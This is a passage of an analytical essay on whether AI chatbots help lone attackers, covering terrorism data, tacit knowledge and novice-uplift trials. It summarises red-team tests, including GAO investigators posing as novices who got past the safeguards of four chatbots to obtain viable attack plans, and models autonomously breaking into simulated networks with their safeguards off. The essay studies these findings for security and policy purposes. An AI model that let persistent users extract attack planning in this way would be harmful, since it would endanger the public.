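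An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 80 of every 100 plotters lack the necessary skill, and that the police stop 60, regardless of skill. Of the 40 who remain, 32 fail and 8 succeed. A database would list 60 foiled plots, 32 failures and 8 successes, so policing would seem to matter almost twice as much as skill. But 20 plotters would have succeeded without the police, and 40 would have succeeded if all the plotters had been skilled and the police had still stopped 60. The lack of skill therefore prevented more attacks than the police did.

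START found 16 American jihadist plots in which the plotters' own plans went wrong. Outsiders also intervened in seven of them. Of the other nine, six failed completely and three partly succeeded.

Statistical models can partly separate the effects of these obstacles. Jensen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 1,532 pairings of a person with a violent plot. The regression estimates how much each factor changes the odds that anyone used a weapon when the other factors stay the same. Those odds were about ten times as high for plotters who had acquired a weapon, and more than 90 percent lower when there was an informant or a tip from the public. They found no statistically significant effect of acting alone, military experience or training for the plot.

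The first of these results is nearly true by definition, since nobody can use a weapon he does not have. The result for training is also less informative than it looks. The estimate is so imprecise that training could have cut the odds by about two thirds or nearly doubled them. The variable records only whether people trained, not whether they became skilled. Those who trained may also have done so because their plans were harder in ways the model did not measure.

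The European data give some support to the idea that skill matters. People with military training or experience killed an average of 2.29 people, compared with 1.47 for those without it, or 0.68 if Breivik is left out. The authorities also prevented a smaller share of their attacks, 18 percent compared with 36 percent. But only 22 people in the database had such a background, so two or three deadly attacks could account for the difference. Military service may also give people confidence and discipline, so even a real difference would not show that practical skill was the cause. Ellis and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these figures and point out that the deadliest attacker in their data had no military training.

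The records are weakest on persistence and instructions. Persistence is hard to study because the records include so few of the people who gave up. As for instructions, researchers can sometimes establish that a plotter had read a manual, but seldom whether it was accurate, whether he understood it, or whether he would have managed without it.

Attacks that went ahead are more informative, because the attackers had kept going, found some kind of weapon and avoided arrest. Most still did limited harm. In Europe, a third of the attacks killed someone, and in the United States, about a third of those meant to harm at least four people did so. The remaining explanations are a lack of practical skill, conditions at the target, the response of bystanders and police, luck, and limited ambition. The last is possible even in the American cases, because where few people were hurt, Jensen and colleagues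 judged the intention from the plotter's statements and his choice of target and weapon. Some of these attackers may never have meant to harm four people.

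## Access to instructions

Instructions for violence were easy to find long before chatbots. Small publishers in the United States once sold them by post, and extremist groups later spread them through online magazines, videos and chat channels. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, and other experts point out in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that a would-be attacker can still find such material fairly easily without AI.

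Some plotters could also ask a person for help. Dass describes "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who used social media to reach strangers abroad and urge them to attack. He thinks some lone actors now turn to chatbots for this kind of support, though he does not think AI has replaced the humans. A chatbot should therefore be compared partly with a remote human adviser. But such advisers were scarce, and a plotter who found one could not be sure he wasn't talking to an undercover officer.

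### Whether having instructions predicted success

In Jensen and colleagues' data, the success rate of American plotters fell by about half between the 1990s, when few people were online, and the 2010s, when nearly everyone was. But policing and plotters' ambitions also grew over that period. Easily available instructions may have encouraged some of that ambition, in which case they could have lowered the success rate while making the worst attacks worse.

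In the study of convicted attackers in England and Wales, the internet mattered more to lone actors and pairs than to members of groups, but lone actors and pairs did not complete their plans more often. This comparison is rough too. Lone actors and pairs may have relied on the internet because they had nobody to teach them, and they might have done even worse without it.

Neither comparison directly measures who had instructions, and possession would be a poor measure anyway. In Britain, possessing a document likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime, so the court records include people who collected such material and never tried to attack anyone. Other people have instructions they cannot follow. The evidence does not suggest that easier access made plotters in general more successful, but it is too indirect to rule out an effect on complicated plots. Those plots are a small part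 of the total, so an average that includes attacks needing almost no instructions would hide such an effect.

### What a chatbot adds to a text

Suppose that someone who has never knitted wants to make a jumper from an old Norwegian pattern. A search engine helps her find the pattern, and a translation program helps her read it. Adjusting it for the wool she has and working out why her third row looks nothing like the picture used to require an experienced knitter. A chatbot can attempt all four tasks in one conversation and explain the same step as many times as she needs.

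A chatbot differs most from a manual in the last two tasks. A manual's writer has to guess what readers already know, what they have available and where they will get stuck. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that counters terrorist use of the internet, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he told DW that AI models change speed, ease and comprehensiveness, and that having a coach is quite different from having a manual.

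Speed could matter more than it seems to, because Righetti's estimates suggest that many people drop out early. If plotters need six weeks to find and understand instructions, some will give up before they finish reading. If an adviser cut this to a day, more of them would reach the next stage, even if it told them nothing they could not have found themselves. However, some of these additional people would be the least committed, and they might well give up at the next difficulty.

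### Errors that a novice cannot spot

Chatbots make mistakes, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. Novices most need the answers, but they lack the knowledge an expert would use to notice errors. A beginning knitter who follows a wrong answer only has to unravel a row, but in dangerous work the first sign of a mistake may be an injury or an arrest.

Printed instructions contain errors too, but many people have read a well-known text, and some of them have complained about it in public. No one else has read an answer that a chatbot wrote for one user. The answer also depends on what the user has told the chatbot, and a novice may leave out an important detail because he does not recognize its importance. Asking the chatbot to check its work helps with some mistakes, but it may repeat others.

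Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and the instructions for each step are right 98 percent of the time, the whole set is right only about 67 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, the figure is about 90 percent. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them.) A gain in reliability that a reader would hardly notice in a single answer can therefore make a large difference to a long set of instructions. Models have become much more reliable in recent years, so the errors of older models are not a safe guide to how much protection errors still provide.

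### What chatbots release when tested

Several organisations have tested how readily chatbots give out this kind of information. A 2024 test in the journal *CTC Sentinel* is now mainly of historical interest because companies have replaced the models it covered. Three newer tests cover models from late 2025 and 2026.

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. According to GMA Network, the accounts claimed to belong to boys in the United States and Ireland. The researchers collected 720 responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots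 Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, and that the most compliant one helped every time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than not.

The researchers also counted how often a chatbot discouraged the user. According to Security Magazine, a response counted only if the chatbot recognised the violent intent, warned of the consequences and encouraged the user to stop. Claude did this in 76 percent of its responses, and none of the others did it consistently. Some chatbots discouraged the user and then gave the information anyway. Discouragement is an obstacle that a plotter would not meet in a manual but might meet with some chatbots. Because the teenagers in the test were invented, it could not measure whether discouragement changes anyone's mind.

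These are troubling results about products that children use. They are weaker evidence about what limits attackers, since some of the scenarios involved attacks that need few instructions. The headline figure also counts help from a chatbot even if the user could have found the same thing with a search engine.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) announced a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, based on real terrorist uses of AI. The researchers put these questions to 27 models. (The organisation gives the number of questions as almost 2,500, and DW as more than 2,300.) They found that about a third of the responses contained usable help beyond what a web search easily turns up, and that 57 percent were full refusals. If none of the refusals contained such help, about three quarters of the other responses did.

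The organisation calls its result a conservative floor. Its researchers asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list. The average over 27 models may also understate the problem, because a plotter needs only one model that answers. However, the key judgement, that an answer was better than a web search, came from people assessing text. Nobody tested this by giving the same problem to one person with a search engine and another with a chatbot and comparing what they learned.

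Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot monitor conversations or withdraw a model after release. Two such models, altered to remove their safeguards, complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. However, Tech Against Terrorism found that openness did not generally distinguish the safer models from the others.

The most elaborate of the three tests came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. The investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario about an explosive device and the other two to one about the electrical grid. In less than 12 hours each, all four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The safeguards reacted in every case, for example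 by refusing a request or removing information, but the investigators got past them.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They would end a test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They then consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested places. They did not build a device, and GAO acknowledged that it could not verify every step. GAO called information "viable" if a person could probably carry out plans made with it, which is a weaker claim than saying the attack would succeed.

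The visits also turned up mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another did not fit the layout of the site. Anyone who visited the sites could have found these errors. A mistake in technical instructions is harder to find, and a lone novice would not have an expert, such as a bomb squad commander, to ask.

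ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform only once. Their four successes in four attempts show that a persistent tester could get such information from widely used products in spring 2026, but not how often an ordinary user would. With only an even chance on each platform, they would still have succeeded on all four one time in sixteen. They were also professionals pretending to be novices, so they could recognise a useful answer and knew what to ask next when they didn't get one.

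GAO says that the information was not new, and that the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim about uplift is plausible, but all four tests used AI, so they measured only the time taken with AI, not how long the same investigators would have needed with the internet alone.

### The companies' replies

The four companies mostly told GAO they were still improving their safeguards. As Mascaro reports, Anthropic accepted that someone persistent enough can extract harmful material from a model, and said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it tried to improve safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four said they had taken steps since the spring to improve their models and safeguards. Only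 a repeat of the test could show how much difference those steps made.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and, as Brinsa reports, concluded that three, or less than 1 percent, fell short of its current policy. This can be consistent with GAO's finding that every platform produced a viable plan, because OpenAI judged individual responses, while GAO judged what its investigators had at the end. If each response had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing something it should not, a user who received 100 responses would have a 63 percent chance of at least one lapse. Responses in a single conversation are not independent, however, and a lapse might reveal very little. A set of answers can also be more useful than any one of them. A low failure rate per response is therefore compatible with a high failure rate per determined user, which is the rate that matters for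 security.

Monitoring can also lead a company to act after the event. One company suspended the undercover account after the testing ended. At two others, parts of the chat history were deleted the next day, though GAO could not tell whether safeguards or a malfunction caused this. By then the investigators had what they wanted, but a real plotter would still have had most of his work ahead of him, so even a late response could matter if it led to a report to the police.

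### From a usable answer to a completed task

All three tests end with someone judging a text. A judgement that instructions are clear and accurate doesn't show that a novice could follow them successfully, and the assessors generally knew more than the people they stood in for. Testing whether novices can succeed requires trials in which they attempt a task with and without AI.

Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the GAO test, concluded from it that a major attack planned with AI is a question of "when — not if". She may be right, but the test cannot be used to estimate the chance because it covers only one stage of a plot. The investigators did not have to obtain the means, stay motivated for months or avoid the attention of neighbours. Dass is more cautious in DW. He expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more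 numerous. If he is right, a rise in the number of attackers who use chatbots would be poor evidence of uplift, just as the number who use search engines would be.

Hadley, by contrast, believes that people who lacked the time, resources or ability can now get much further. He and Dass disagree partly about how many plotters were stuck at this stage. In the invented six-stage example, perfect instructions added little because nine plotters in ten could already find adequate ones. If only half could, perfect instructions might double the number of successes. Nobody has measured this share, and it can't be inferred from the public availability of instructions, since the two men arrested in Belgium in 2025 were still searching for basic information when the police noticed them.

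The share must also vary with the plan. It is presumably close to 100 percent for the simplest attacks, which make up much of the record and need hardly any instructions, so a chatbot can add very little there. It is probably much lower for complicated plans, especially among teenagers and others with no relevant education. A patient and accurate explanation would help most with those plans, but they also require the most physical work afterward.

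## From instructions to practical skill

In the mid-1980s, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were designing a home bread-making machine, but it kneaded the dough badly. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi tell the story in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). The engineers compared X-ray images of the machine's dough with images of a professional baker's, but could not find the fault. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, then trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She and the engineers needed about a year of trial and error to make the machine do something similar.

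The baker had *tacit knowledge*, the part of practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". If he was right, even an honest and careful expert may write instructions that leave out something a beginner needs.

Trained professionals have the same trouble. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some laboratories failed despite such contact.

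Some tacit knowledge is easier to share than the rest. Collins points out in a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), that experts leave some things unwritten because they want to keep them secret or do not realise that a reader would need them. An observer like Tanaka can find these and write them down. By contrast, nobody learns to balance on a bicycle by reading a physicist's explanation of how riders stay upright. Collins thinks that other knowledge, such as how to cycle through the traffic of a particular city, comes only from spending time among people who have it.

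### Kenney's distinction

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, argued that online material gave would-be terrorists mostly abstract technical knowledge (*techne*) rather than the practical knowledge that comes from experience (*mētis*). Many people at the time assumed that would-be terrorists could learn what they needed online, without going to a training camp.

The political scientist James C. Scott had used the same two words in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where he illustrated the difference with the example of a ship's captain. The captain can cross an ocean using charts and general rules, but hands over to a local pilot to enter a harbour, because the pilot knows its currents and sandbanks and how they change with the weather. This kind of practical knowledge is largely the ability to adjust to circumstances that the writer of a general rule could not foresee.

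A beginner following a manual lacks dexterity, and he also may not notice when something has gone wrong or know why it did. People normally learn all three abilities together, by making many attempts while someone more experienced watches. A person planning violence in secret has fewer chances to practise and can seldom ask for an honest opinion of his work, which limits his skill.

Kenney's argument may help explain why American plots did not become more successful as the internet spread. But it was about documents and videos, which cannot respond to a reader's mistakes. An AI model can at least try to, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

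### Training, money and staff

Faisal Shahzad, an American citizen with two university degrees, had training from the Pakistani Taliban as well as documents when he tried to attack Times Square in New York on 1 May 2010. The attack failed and nobody was hurt. Street vendors noticed something was wrong and alerted the police, who arrested him two days later. The group had also given him money, so he was not strictly a lone actor.

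He had kept going for months, obtained what he thought he needed, escaped notice and reached one of the busiest places in the country. The main obstacle left was practical skill, even though people had taught him. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it helps to explain why Jensen and colleagues, who recorded only whether plotters had trained, found no clear effect of training.

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had far greater advantages. It had a great deal of money, several years to work and thousands of members, including graduates in relevant sciences. The police largely left it alone. Its leaders wanted to kill on a vast scale. Their attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital, a small fraction of the harm they had hoped to cause. Another of their weapons programmes killed nobody. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who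 interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), found that the group kept going despite repeated accidents and setbacks.

Aum had persistence, money and time, and it still fell far short of its aims. A lone actor with the same aims would normally do worse, so the group's record can serve as an upper limit for what to expect from one. The limit is only rough, because Danzig and colleagues argue that Aum's rigid hierarchy distorted its leaders' judgement of their own programmes, and a lone actor has no hierarchy. They also did not find the record reassuring, and compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

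In *An Army of One* (2014), Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson studied individuals and small cells who had pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Quite a few had shown an interest and some had tried, but hardly any had come close to causing mass casualties. The study appeared eight years before ChatGPT, so it describes what people managed with books, websites and their own education.

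The best-known exception is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army research laboratory had sent them and had acted alone. He died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker had spent his career acquiring the skill that others lacked. An adviser could not quickly give a novice that experience, but might be more useful to someone who already had some of it.

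Even governments have struggled to pass on this kind of expertise. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied former state programmes, mainly the Soviet and American ones, for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that the knowledge belonged to teams more than to individuals or files. A site that received another site's documents often could not repeat its work without help from the people who had done it, and secrecy added to the problem by keeping specialists apart. Expertise also faded when teams broke up. If she is right, stolen or leaked documents are less useful than they seem, and a person working alone lacks colleagues as well as experience.

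All this evidence concerns ambitious plans. The need for practical skill explains why individuals rarely carry them out, but it explains little about the simple attacks that make up most recorded cases.

### The case that the barrier is overstated

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research institute, dispute this reasoning in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that AI companies and their testers underestimate the danger by assuming that the necessary skills cannot be put into words.

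Brent and McKelvey's argument has three parts. First, people without formal expertise, such as Breivik, have sometimes carried out complicated technical work. Second, scientists have managed to describe much difficult laboratory work in writing. Third, a demanding task can be broken into the things a person must get right, and an assessor can check whether an AI model describes each one correctly. Brent and McKelvey did this for one laboratory procedure with three models from 2024, and judged that all three could guide a user through it accurately.

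The bread machine partly supports them. The twist in the baker's hands seemed impossible to explain until someone watched closely, and then it could be described in a sentence. Much tacit knowledge may be unwritten only because nobody had a reason to write it down. Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text, including practitioners' discussions of what went wrong and how they fixed it, so a model may learn much that no manual contains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites a test of specialised questions about troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The best model answered 43.8 percent correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

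But putting knowledge into words doesn't give the reader the skill. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins argued in *The Bread-Making Machine* (2007) that the bread machine had not absorbed the baker's knowledge. In their view, it worked because its makers had simplified the task and its owners supplied the judgement it lacked, for example in deciding whether a loaf was any good. A person following a chatbot's advice must likewise do the physical work, notice what happened and describe it accurately before the chatbot can help with the next step.

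Breivik's case shows that someone without formal training can get past the barrier, but not how many people would. If one novice in fifty could learn a difficult task from text, Brent and McKelvey would have real successes to cite, and Kenney would have forty-nine failures for each one. Breivik was also extraordinarily patient, and turning instructions into skill may depend on patience.

Brent and McKelvey also assessed text, not people trying to use it. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a small pilot to test people directly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "real uplift" for a gain in what a person can do, rather than what they know. The researchers gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a standard, harmless three-day exercise. Five had only the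 internet, and five also had an AI model. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

If AI made no difference, groups this small would still show a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. An expert also stepped in when participants got stuck, which a lone actor could not count on. The gap narrowed on the second attempts, though the published figures for the group without AI are slightly inconsistent. The pilot is consistent with real uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues write, but far too small to establish it.

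The scores are less instructive than an episode from the preparations, when an earlier version of the chatbot, which could use sound and video, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Its instructions were plausible for laboratory machines in general but wrong for the one in the room. Scott's captain would have the same problem in an unfamiliar harbour. The model in the final study seemed not to have this fault, although its users complained about having to search through very long answers.

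Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They think lone actors mainly gain information and help with solving problems, while organised groups can do more with the same help because they have the people and equipment to act on it. The largest trial they cite, with 153 novices, found no significant improvement in completing laboratory tasks with AI help. But it used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

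Brent and McKelvey are probably right that tacit knowledge is a poor foundation for lasting confidence. The part of it that experts could have written down but didn't is shrinking, because a model can supply it on request. Practice, judgement and manual skill are harder to convey in words, and the evidence so far suggests that lacking them still stops most novices who attempt difficult work. Whether that continues depends partly on how well a model can see and correct what its user is doing, which tests of written answers do not measure.

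### Where no physical work remains

Breaking into a computer network is a useful contrast because an AI agent can do all the work itself. The harm is usually theft or disruption, not killing, but the case shows how the skill barrier changes when the user doesn't have to carry out the attack by hand.

The UK AI Security Institute tests this on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported the first success, in a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute then built harder networks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute and a security firm spent five months on the hardest, called Zero Energy, and that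 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin, a typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took about 43 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

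Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this one network. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. Small improvements on each step can also sharply raise the success rate on a long task. If the 32 steps of the April test were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96 percent of the time would complete about 3 attacks in 10, and one that succeeded 99.7 percent of the time would complete about 9 in 10.

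The AI Security Institute's earlier networks contained a weak path for a model to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network had no deliberately planted route and that the models needed no human help. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which the institute had seen in its ranges before. Adjusting to an unfamiliar system like this is close to what Kenney meant by practical knowledge. In this field, then, a user needs neither the instructions nor the know-how, because an AI system has acquired both.

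OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. With such a model, the user's own skill would in effect not matter. The institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached that level.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The test therefore measured skill almost separately from the other stages of a plot, because it removed the chance of being noticed and the difficulty of getting a model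 to cooperate, both of which a real intruder would face.

Safeguards protect the public only while the most capable models remain under their developers' control. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. But the institute warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large advances that began in spring 2026, so the wait may be longer.

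### Whether offenders have changed

If AI has made skill unnecessary for some computer crime, we might expect large numbers of unskilled people to have taken it up. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of this in online forums where people discuss and trade the means to commit such crimes. From an archive of more than 100 million posts, they drew 97,895 AI-related discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these, and one read more than 20,000 others. They later added a sample running to July 2026.

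They found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had lowered the barrier for novices. People who could already program used chatbots to save time on routine coding, much as legitimate programmers do. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of chatbots and mostly preferred ready-made programs. Chatbots marketed to criminals attracted excited discussion but almost no credible accounts of success. AI had a bigger effect on fraud and spam, where offenders already relied on automation and wanted to produce more text and images.

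The history of these communities suggests why. In the 1990s, newcomers learned from experienced hackers in something like an apprenticeship. Skilled people then began to sell finished tools, and later whole services, to customers who did not understand how they worked. Much of the tacit knowledge had been built into products long before chatbots existed, just as the baker's twist had been built into a machine. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a lack of technical skill no longer limited most of these offenders, and helping people with something they can already do adds little. The forums also offered newcomers company and status, which many valued as much as the knowledge.

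The researchers also attribute the slow spread of AI among offenders partly to safeguards. Forum users complained that these made the mainstream models harder to misuse, and the resulting cost and inconvenience discouraged large-scale use. The two studies are compatible because the institute measured what a model could do with these protections switched off, while the researchers examined what a particular group of people had done with the models available to them.

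Open forums give only a partial view, because professional criminals and state hackers mostly do not use them, and someone with a profitable new method has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that successful methods have usually led to a visible trade in tools and advice, and they found no such trade for AI-driven hacking. Their inference is reasonable for the period they studied. But their data end four months before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and an agent that needs no skilled user could spread differently from a coding assistant that needs one.

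## Trials of AI help for novices and experts

Laboratory work, unlike hacking, still needs a person to do it, so the benefit of AI depends on the user as well as the model. Exams test only the model. In the virology test on which a model outscored specialists, experts had written the questions in the correct technical terms. A novice has to think of the questions, notice wrong answers and do the lab work.

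In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by lot to work either with AI or with the internet alone, and compare how many in each group succeed. If people chose for themselves, those who picked AI might also be keener or better with computers, and their success could have little to do with the model. Drawing lots spreads such differences evenly on average. Any gap between the groups must then come from either the AI or luck, and the researchers can calculate how large a gap luck is likely to produce.

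### The Active Site trial

The largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

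The participants attempted a warm-up exercise, three core tasks and a measurement task. The core tasks modelled the laboratory side of making a virus, but used low-risk materials. Participants received goals without instructions, worked without human guidance and could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial tested their capabilities rather than the help available to the public.

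The group without AI had slightly less access to the internet than a real plotter without AI would have. The researchers blocked email, messaging and the AI summaries in search results, and participants could read forums but not post questions. A real plotter could ask strangers for help, so the comparison may have favoured AI a little.

Before the trial began, the researchers had named their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, or 5.2 percent, compared with five of the 76 without it, or 6.6 percent. The rates for single tasks come from Active Site's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

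| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up exercise | 82% | 78% |
| Core: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core: DNA work | 16% | 18% |
| Core: production | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### How much the result rules out

Nine people finished the core tasks, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the nine in that group about 75% of the time. The main result therefore gives no sign that AI helped people finish.

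The trial is also only weak evidence that AI did not help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. (The method for calculating such an interval captures the true value in about 95 trials out of 100.) The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

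The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculated afterwards that, with so few people finishing, a trial like theirs would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36 percent of the time and a tripling about 73 percent of the time.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true ratio lies in that interval and an 85.5 percent chance that it is above 1. For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

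The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still probably the best available summary of how mid-2025 models affected novices' lab work. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

The results also show that participants who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at others. Participants could attempt the production task only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who completed production and the DNA work had completed the whole core sequence. In the group without AI, 12 percent completed production and 18 percent completed the DNA work. If success at the two were unrelated, about 2 percent would have completed both, but 6.6 percent did. In the group with AI, about 3 percent would have been expected to complete both, and 5.2 percent did. A few capable people in each group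 did well at everything, which limits how much help with a single task can add.

The task in the ten-person Los Alamos pilot, by contrast, turned out to be too easy. According to the published totals, four of the five people with AI and three of the five without it had finished after two attempts. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a good test is one hardly anybody can pass without AI. Active Site's experience suggests that such a test is informative only if AI makes a large difference. If the difference is small, few people in either group succeed, and detecting it takes many more participants.

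Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise against pursuing statistical significance. They would rather split the work into segments, let every participant attempt each segment even after failing the previous one, and record in detail where people get stuck. These records would help explain how AI helps. But the Active Site data suggest a modest benefit, which only a trial with large groups could distinguish from luck.

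### Getting further without finishing

Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the steps, all but the last step of the DNA work. These 21 results are not independent, because a group that leads at one step starts the next one ahead. A statistical model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result gives an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

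The benefit was clearest in cell culture. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 62 percent without it. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference among all participants narrowly missed significance. The researchers also tested four tasks without adjusting for multiple comparisons. Even if AI had no effect, at least one of four independent tests would come out significant nearly one time in five.

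More than half of the people without AI also succeeded at cell culture, a skill novices traditionally learn from a mentor. For many of them, reading and watching videos was evidently enough.

Faster early progress may matter even when it doesn't raise the number of people who finish. The trial stopped after eight weeks, and with more time, the people who had got further might have been more likely to finish. They might equally have got stuck at the next hard step, as many people with AI did in the DNA work.

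### Why the models did not help more

The participants with AI sent it an average of 23 messages a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some laboratory skills better than text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

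Between the second week and the eighth, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people who did not have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the first group's disappointment seems to have been with the models rather than with the work in general.

LLMs may not have helped the novices because text cannot replace practice, or because the text was often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reasons in the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their analysis, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, concentrates on the DNA work, which began with planning that participants could do entirely at a computer.

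Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options at once, including the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. So 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had a faulty plan, regardless of their laboratory skill.

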